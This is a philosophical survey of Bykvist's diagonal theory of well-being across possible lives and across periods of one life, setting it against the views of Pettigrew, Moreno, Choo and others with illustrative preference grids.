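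Another objection concerns people who have good reason to be attached to the lives they have. Bykvist imagines that the deafblind writer and activist Helen Keller prefers her life with her disabilities, because a life without them would contain few of the experiences and achievements she cares about. Without them she would have preferred that life, and favoured it slightly more strongly:

| | Life without disabilities | Life with disabilities |
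|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes without disabilities | 20 | −10 |
| Her attitudes with disabilities | 5 | 15 |

By 20 to 15, the life without disabilities is better for her. Should she then wish that she had been born without them?

Bykvist gives three replies. First, what someone ought to wish depends on more than her own well-being, and she might reasonably want slightly less well-being and more moral, political or artistic achievement. Second, even from a purely self-interested point of view, the strength of a wish should depend partly on whether it can come true, and hers cannot. Third, the diagonal view applies only when other things are equal, so if achievements contribute directly to well-being, her actual life may be better for her. This third reply works only for someone who gives up a purely attitude-based theory. Without it, Bykvist has to accept that she would have been a little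 better off without her disabilities, whatever she now thinks. The first two replies explain only why she need not wish she had been without them.

### From well-being to choice

In his 2006 paper on prudence, Bykvist applies the same idea to what a person ought to do. Her choice should depend on how she will feel about a life while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it had she never led it. If we assume, as Bykvist does in 2018, that prudence requires us to maximize our own well-being, the man should stay single and the philosopher should move to Sweden. Neither needs to predict which option they will choose. This is an advantage over deferring to actual preferences, and over permitting only ratifiable acts, which would leave the man with no right option.

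The diagonal view is fair to a person's possible selves only in the sense that each self has a say about its own life and no other. Fairness between people matters partly because one person's gain can be another's loss, but only one of the man's possible selves will ever exist. If he stays single, there is no disappointed husband who could complain. Taken literally, fairness might also favour a compromise, such as a life that every possible self finds tolerable, but the diagonal view gives no weight to that.

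A single act also rarely determines a whole life. Bricker calls an act ideally prudent if it keeps open the best life still available. This may be too optimistic. Suppose moving to Wyoming would give the man the best life available if he stayed for good, but he would give up after one miserable winter. Moving is still ideally prudent by Bricker's definition, because he *could* stay.

Uncertainty raises a further difficulty. Bricker thinks the account extends routinely to risky choices if we replace the value of each life with its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. But an expected value depends on how far apart the numbers are. A person choosing between a life she would certainly favour at 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0 needs to know the distances between these attitudes as well as their order. Bykvist claims to need only higher and lower,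 which is enough to rank lives but not to make most actual decisions, since they involve uncertainty.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a person's present attitudes a larger role. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book whose title is a nod to Bykvist's 2006 paper, treats the person's selves at different times as a group whose values a rational choice should combine. Aneri is deciding whether to train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. At present she values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so conservation would suit her better. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more:

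| | Value by her present attitudes | Value by the attitudes she would have in that career |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If we ignore her past selves and give her present self the weight α, her future self gets the remaining 1 − α. The police career then scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, and choose conservation if α is greater. The diagonal method uses her attitudes once she is in each career, so it gives the police career the higher score, 10 against 5, as Pettigrew's method does when α is zero.

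The two philosophers are closer than this suggests. Like Bykvist, Pettigrew leaves out what Aneri would think of conservation *as a police officer*, so he gives no weight to attitudes about careers she doesn't pursue. He does add the attitudes she has before she chooses, which belong to both of her possible lives. Bykvist's grid has no place for them, because he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. The two philosophers also address different questions, since one could accept that Aneri would be better off in the police and still think it rational for her to act partly on her present values. Bykvist (2021) reviewed Pettigrew's book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, in *Mind*.

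Combining selves in this way creates a technical problem, which Pettigrew illustrates with a decision about adopting a child called Sophie. At every stage, the prospective parent would put the expected value of adopting at 2 and of not adopting at 1, so adopting seems better. But Sophie might be an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent's feelings about each possibility would change as evidence came in. If we calculate a separate score for each personality and each way the parent's attitudes might develop, giving equal weight to each of three times, the expected score for adopting falls to 0. The recommendation reverses only because we described the options in more detail. Pettigrew's answer is to describe them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

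### Pills that change what we want

The diagonal view looks least attractive when someone can change her attitudes deliberately. Suppose a pill would make a woman love a modest life to degree 9. Without it, she would lead an ambitious life and love it to degree 6. The diagonal view implies that the modest life is better for her, even if the thought of it now appals her.

On this view, taking such a pill is not always prudent. In one of Bricker's examples, a pill would make a man the slave of a wicked master and cause him always to prefer whatever actually happens to him. He would rank his life above every alternative and still be miserable. If prudence meant only leading the life one prefers, taking the pill would make him prudent. On the diagonal view, taking it is his worst option, because he would disfavour his life as a slave. The view therefore gives grounds for rejecting pills that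 change only how a person ranks her lives, but no similar grounds for rejecting pills that make her positively love the life she gets.

Bricker worries about a "complacency pill" that would leave someone completely satisfied with whatever happened. He replies that the satisfied person might not be the person who took the pill. A sharp enough break in someone's preferences is like death, so taking the pill would be like suicide. This may be right about total complacency, but if we apply it widely, it treats changes that people survive as deaths. Moving to Wyoming also transforms the philosopher's preferences, and Bricker thinks the philosopher survives to enjoy the result. He allows that survival may come in degrees, and perhaps the suddenness of the change matters. Even so, a woman would surely survive a pill that changed her ambitions but left her memories, friendships and sense of humour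 alone.

Bykvist assumes that the attitudes in his grid have already passed tests such as autonomy and authenticity. If love produced by a pill fails one of these tests, the 9 does not count, which leaves a gap in the grid, and the theory implies nothing about whether the modest life would be good, bad or neutral for her. If the love passes, the 9 counts in full. The assumption does not settle whether the love passes, or whether a pill differs in any important way from upbringing, advertising or moving to Wyoming.

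Philosophers who base well-being on desires disagree about how much of this to accept. Chris Heathwood defends a theory on which getting what one actually wants is good in itself, even if the desire was artificially produced. He explains the apparent exceptions as cases where satisfying a desire frustrates the person's other desires. If the modest life contains more satisfaction overall, his theory supports taking the pill. Dale Dorsey resists the idea that a preference-based theory commits us to engineering our preferences. Pointing out that such schemes often fail would not be enough to defend this position, because we can stipulate that this pill works.

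A more promising way to resist is to grant that the modest life would be better for her but deny that this gives her a prudential reason to acquire the attitudes that make it better. Bykvist cannot say this while he assumes that prudence requires us to maximize our well-being. He can still say, as he does about Helen Keller, that prudence is not all that matters, and that the woman might refuse the pill for the sake of what she could achieve without it.

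## Attitudes that change during one life

Bykvist's grid for possible lives assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout any one life, but few people do. When attitudes change within a life, the person holds each of the conflicting attitudes at some time, so we can't set any of them aside as belonging to a life the person never leads.

### Which past preferences still count

Tom's sister now favours selling their parents' house, but less strongly than she once opposed it. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether preference utilitarians should always, sometimes or never give such past preferences the same weight as present ones. Always doing so could require us to choose a world where everyone is dead, but which contains everything they wanted, over a world whose living inhabitants have the experiences they want. A compromise would count past preferences only when they don't compete with present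 ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that the intrinsic value of satisfying a preference can't depend on which other preferences exist.

In a 2003 paper, Bykvist proposed a rule that does not discriminate against the past. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch 2013) describes the rule as counting a preference about a certain time only if it has "full inside support". Roughly, the person must have a matching preference at that time. The sister's old opposition to the sale doesn't count because she no longer opposes it when Tom comes to sell. A future preference about the present would not count either if she did not share it now. Bykvist's reason is that we should respect a person's autonomy at each stage of her life.

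It is less clear how the rule applies to the dead. On Sarch's reading, a wish about what happens after one's death can have full inside support, although a dead person has no "inside" to provide it. That would protect deathbed wishes but would also seem to bring back the problem of the empty world. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, attributes to Bykvist the stricter condition that a preference must exist at the same time as its object, which would exclude such wishes.

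Sarch objects that the rule ignores regret. In an example from Bricker, a man achieves all the goals of his youth but looks back on them in old age with disgust. Sarch thinks a desire theorist should say that this regret makes the man's life go worse. Under Bykvist's rule the regret makes no difference, because the man had no matching wish for a different life when he was young.

In *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, McKerlie (2007) rejected three general approaches to such conflicts: taking the values of both times into account, relying on one's present values, and judging what happens at each time by the values one will hold then. The third is the closest to Bykvist's. McKerlie proposed starting instead from the idea that people have more well-being if they respond positively to the way their lives are going. In his reply, *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational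 Choice, Changes in Values over Time’*, Bykvist (2007) agreed with most of McKerlie's points and conceded that his own theory faced some of the difficulties McKerlie had raised, but questioned how far McKerlie's proposal did better. Positive responses are also central to Bykvist's later account of well-being at a time.

### Youth and old age

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described someone who prefers an adventurous youth to a quiet old age while young, and has the opposite preference when old. Bykvist represents the case with a grid like the one for possible lives, except that the rows and columns now stand for periods of a single life:

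| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Her attitudes in old age | 1 | 2 |

The 4 and the 2 are synchronic attitudes, which she has during a period towards that same period. The two 1s are diachronic attitudes, which she has in one period towards the other. Each number represents her overall attitude to everything that happens in her life during the period.

If we relativized the verdict to her attitudes in each period, there would be no stable answer to whether her life had become better or worse. Bykvist therefore adopts *diagonalism* about times: a period is good for a person if and only if she favours it while living through it, and the more strongly she favours it, the better it is. In Nagel's case we compare 4 with 2, so both periods are good for her, but her youth was better. If the 2 were a 6, her old age would be better. Her diachronic attitudes don't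 affect either verdict.

Diagonalism about times, like diagonalism about possible lives, sometimes ranks one period above another even though the person prefers the lower-ranked period during both. Bykvist accepts this for the same reasons he accepts it for possible lives.

Besides its stable verdicts, he gives two main arguments for the view. The first is that a period can be good for someone only if it "resonates" with her while she is living it, meaning that she cares about it and does not feel alienated from it. It would be odd to say that a period resonated with her if she was indifferent to it at the time. This argument supports only part of diagonalism, because even if a good period must resonate with a person at the time, her earlier hopes for it or later feelings about it could still make it better or worse.

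The second argument concerns periods of life that a person can't grasp at other times. A young child may be unable to imagine adulthood, and the adult may not remember early childhood. Neither then has an attitude to the other's period, so two cells in the grid are blank. Diagonalism still lets us compare the periods, because it uses only the child's attitude to childhood and the adult's attitude to adulthood.

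### Wishes about the rest of one's life

Bykvist denies that synchronic attitudes alone determine how good a whole life is, because people also care about the order of events. Someone may want to work hard before receiving gratitude, or prefer a relationship that improves to one that gets worse. If only synchronic attitudes mattered, we could judge each period of a life separately, but this would leave out such preferences.

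His most telling example is an author who finishes her greatest work and then falls into a coma. While writing, she wants the manuscript to be sent off and published, and this happens after she has lost all her attitudes:

| | While writing | In the coma |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes while writing | 1 | 2 |
| Her attitudes in the coma | | |

Diagonalism implies that the first period is good for her but assigns no level of well-being to the second. (If having no attitudes counts as neutral well-being, the first period is better.) Bykvist thinks this is acceptable as an account of how she is doing at each time. But the publication of her work should surely count for something in her life as a whole.

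Bykvist describes two similar cases. In the first, a child growing up in adversity longs for the fulfilling adult life that she eventually has. Getting that life should count in her favour, but it doesn't make her childhood less bad, since "your life is not fulfilling yet." In the second, which comes from McKerlie, an artist is too depressed to value her achievements at the time but comes to appreciate them later. He says this appreciation adds to her lifetime well-being but does not improve the years of depression.

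This seems to depart from his 2003 rule, at least as Sarch describes it. The artist's later appreciation of her life isn't supported by any favourable attitude she had to it at the time, yet Bykvist now counts it. He could presumably treat the regret of Bricker's old man the same way, as making the man's life worse without making his youth worse.

### Two tests for the rival versions

Bykvist uses these attitudes to other times to choose between the object-version, the satisfaction-version and the attitude-version of preferentialism. On the attitude-version, the good thing is the person's act of favouring something.

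All three versions are compatible with diagonalism as long as a person's attitudes concern only the present. If she favours a period while living it, that period contains her attitude, its object and the combination of the two. But when she favours a past or future period, the attitude and its object lie at different times. The attitude-version would place the good at the time of the attitude, and the object-version would place it at the time of the object.

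This creates a problem for each version, if we assume that equally strong favouring and disfavouring cancel out. The first test is for the attitude-version:

| | First period | Second period | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in the first period | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Her attitudes in the second period | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The attitude-version adds up all the attitudes she has during each period. Both rows sum to zero, so her life doesn't improve, even though she dislikes the first period while living it and likes the second.

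For the object-version we change the positions of the numbers:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in the first period | −2 | −4 |
| Her attitudes in the second period | 2 | 4 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0 |

On the object-version, which adds up her attitudes *towards* each period, her well-being again does not improve. If we count only the attitudes she has during each period towards that same period (the diagonal), her well-being rises from −2 to 4 in both cases.

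Another of Bykvist's objections relies on the principle that how well off someone is at a time should depend only on facts about that time. He puts less weight on this principle because it seems to imply that knowledge of the past can't make a person's life better now. The two tests don't rely on it.

The satisfaction-version can avoid both problems because a diachronic attitude's satisfaction consists of two things at different times. Its defenders can therefore hold that only satisfied synchronic attitudes affect well-being at a time, while satisfied diachronic attitudes improve the life as a whole. Bykvist leaves open whether this good has no location in time or belongs to a scattered time made up of the two periods. Either way, it makes neither period better. Preferentialists therefore have a reason to choose the satisfaction-version even if they reject his 1998 argument for it.

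The theory also can't rank many pairs of lives, because Bykvist doesn't say how much diachronic attitudes count. Suppose we score a life by adding its synchronic attitudes to its diachronic ones, after multiplying the latter by a weight *w*. A life with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) scores 6, while one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) scores 4 + 4*w*. The second life is better if and only if *w* is greater than one half. Bykvist suggests that the weight may depend on how long the person held the attitude, how she acquired it, how closely connected she is psychologically to her other self, and how valuable its object is.

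### Moreno's two questions

Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that Bykvist's two tests depend on conflating how well off someone is during a period with how good that period is for them.

In one example, someone owns a watch and a ring throughout their life. When young, they value the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When old, they value the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. We add 10 and −5 to find out how well the two objects suit them in youth, and 10 and −3 to find out how good the watch is for them over their whole life. Both questions make sense, and their answers don't conflict.

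Periods of life are harder to think about because each is both a time when the person has attitudes and something they have attitudes towards. Moreno uses the same numbers for Nagel's case:

| | Youth | Old age | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in youth | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Attitudes in old age | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Column sum | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The row sums measure how well *off* the person is, which is 5 in youth and 4 in old age. The column sums measure how good each period is *for* them, which is 7 for youth and 2 for old age. Both pairs add up to 9, the value of the whole life. The diagonal numbers, 10 and 7, measure neither how well off the person is nor how good each period is for them.

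Moreno can now find an improvement in each of Bykvist's tests. In the first test, the person is equally well off in both periods, but the column sums are −6 and 6, so the later period is much better for her. In the second test, the periods are equally good for her, but the row sums are −6 and 6, so she is much better off in the later period.

She also explains why diagonalism nevertheless seems right. Suppose a young man loves grapes and knows that he will dislike them when he is old. If asked about having grapes in old age, he may answer favourably, but he is probably thinking about how much he would enjoy them now. He doesn't really care whether his older self has any. Moreno calls such attitudes counterfactual. If all the numbers off the diagonal represent attitudes of this kind, the young and old selves don't really disagree, and we should ignore those numbers.

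But the young man might genuinely object to his older self owning a ring, and Moreno sees no good reason to leave out such an attitude when we ask how well off he is in his youth. She accepts that many people regret their difficult pasts, but suspects that the regret is seldom as strong as their dislike was at the time. The equal and opposite numbers in Bykvist's tests therefore lead us to imagine counterfactual attitudes.

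Bykvist's goods of a whole life provide a partial answer, because frustrating the young man's objection to the ring can still make the man's life worse overall. If diachronic attitudes have the same weight as synchronic ones, Bykvist's total for Moreno's example is 10 + 7 − 5 − 3 = 9, the same as hers. They then disagree only about whether the −5 and −3 also make the person worse off at particular times. Moreno's account has the advantage that lifetime well-being is the sum of well-being at different times.

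Her practical examples are less convincing. She suggests that if we want to comfort a friend when they are worst off, we should look for the period with the lowest row sum. Suppose Bykvist's child in adversity has an attitude of −1 towards her childhood and 2 towards her adulthood, and keeps both attitudes as an adult. Both rows then sum to 1, so by this test she needs comfort equally in both periods. Diagonalism assigns −1 to her childhood and 2 to her adulthood, which implies that we should comfort her as a child.

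Moreno also says that the column sum measures how much a person would gain from an additional period of life. But during that period the person would also have attitudes to the rest of her life, which would add a row to the grid as well as a column. The column sum is correct only if those further attitudes add up to zero.

### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

Other desire theorists think that a satisfied wish about another time benefits the person at some particular time or not at all. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, tests their views with two examples. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then, which she did. Gary wants to live in Japan when he is twenty-one. He later loses all interest, and at thirty his company sends him there for two years.

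| When the benefit occurs | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When the person has the desire | At fifty | At twenty-one |
| When the desired thing happens | At university | At thirty |
| At the later of the two times | At fifty | At thirty |
| At a scattered time made up of both | At both times taken together | At both times taken together |
| Only if the two times coincide | Never | Never |
| Choo's view | At fifty | Never |

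Choo thinks only the last row gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but reports that not everyone shares these intuitions. The view also rests on two principles. First, a person can't benefit at a time when she lacks the relevant desire, which rules out Gary's benefiting at thirty. Second, she can't benefit before all the conditions for the benefit are in place, which rules out his benefiting at twenty-one. Helen satisfies both principles at fifty, when she has the desire and the singing has already happened.

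Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, defends the opposite view, that satisfying lost desires does affect a person's well-being. He argues that later events can settle facts about an earlier time, just as a shooting turns out to have been a killing if the victim later dies. Choo replies that if a desire can be satisfied before the desired event happens, it should also be possible for a desire to be satisfied before it exists. Suppose a woman will want in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will be. Her desire would then already have been satisfied in 1999, which is absurd.

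Choo's first principle shows that resonance need not lead to diagonalism. A past or future event can resonate with someone now, because she can want it now. To reach diagonalism, Bykvist needs the stronger claim that a period of someone's life must resonate with her while she is living it.

The two philosophers also disagree about the author in the coma. On Choo's view, the publication of her manuscript doesn't benefit her, because she no longer wants it when it happens. This treats her like Gary, although he changed his mind and she never did. Bykvist can say that the publication made her life better, and perhaps that Gary's abandoned wish deserves less weight.

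Choo objects to both of Bykvist's suggestions about the timing of such a benefit. Someone who enjoyed only the first half of a football match did not enjoy herself at the time made up of both halves. Similarly, the author doesn't want publication at the time made up of her working life and her coma. And if the benefit has no location in time, that needs explaining, since both the desire and its object have one. Bykvist answers that the benefit belongs to the overall structure of a life, which no single period has. This answer works well for a lifelong project like the manuscript, but it is less clear that Gary's two years in Japan improve the structure of his life.

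### Brief and lasting desires

Bykvist avoids questions about duration by assuming that all periods are equally long and that attitudes don't change within them. Mariqueo-Russell shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose that the benefit of satisfying a desire is proportional to its strength at that moment. A driver's sudden urge to shout at another motorist may then matter more than a moderate wish, held for years, to finish writing a book. And if the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last page, finishing the book does her much less good than it would have done moments earlier.

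Mariqueo-Russell proposes that the benefit of satisfying a desire should depend on the desire's average strength over its whole existence and on how long the person has held it. Additional time would add less and less, so a weak desire could not become overwhelmingly important just by lasting. Suppose one desire grows from 2 to 4 to 6 over three equal periods, while another fades from 6 to 4 to 2 over the same time. Satisfying either at the end would count equally, because both average 4 and have lasted equally long. If only their strength at the end mattered, satisfying the first would count three times as much.

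Some people will think the growing desire should count for more. Mariqueo-Russell replies that satisfying it often *feels* better and that people usually want such feelings too, so this further desire can account for the difference. The proposal also seems to favor delay, since waiting until evening to go for a run makes the desire to run last longer. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that leave the timing open, but not for thirst, where waiting frustrates the desire to be free from discomfort.

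The proposal conflicts with diagonalism if it is an account of well-being at a time, because how much a person benefits now would depend on how strongly she wanted the thing in the past. It fits more easily into Bykvist's account of lifetime well-being. In 2003 he tentatively held that a preference matters more the longer it lasts, and he thinks duration may be one of the factors that determine how much diachronic attitudes count.
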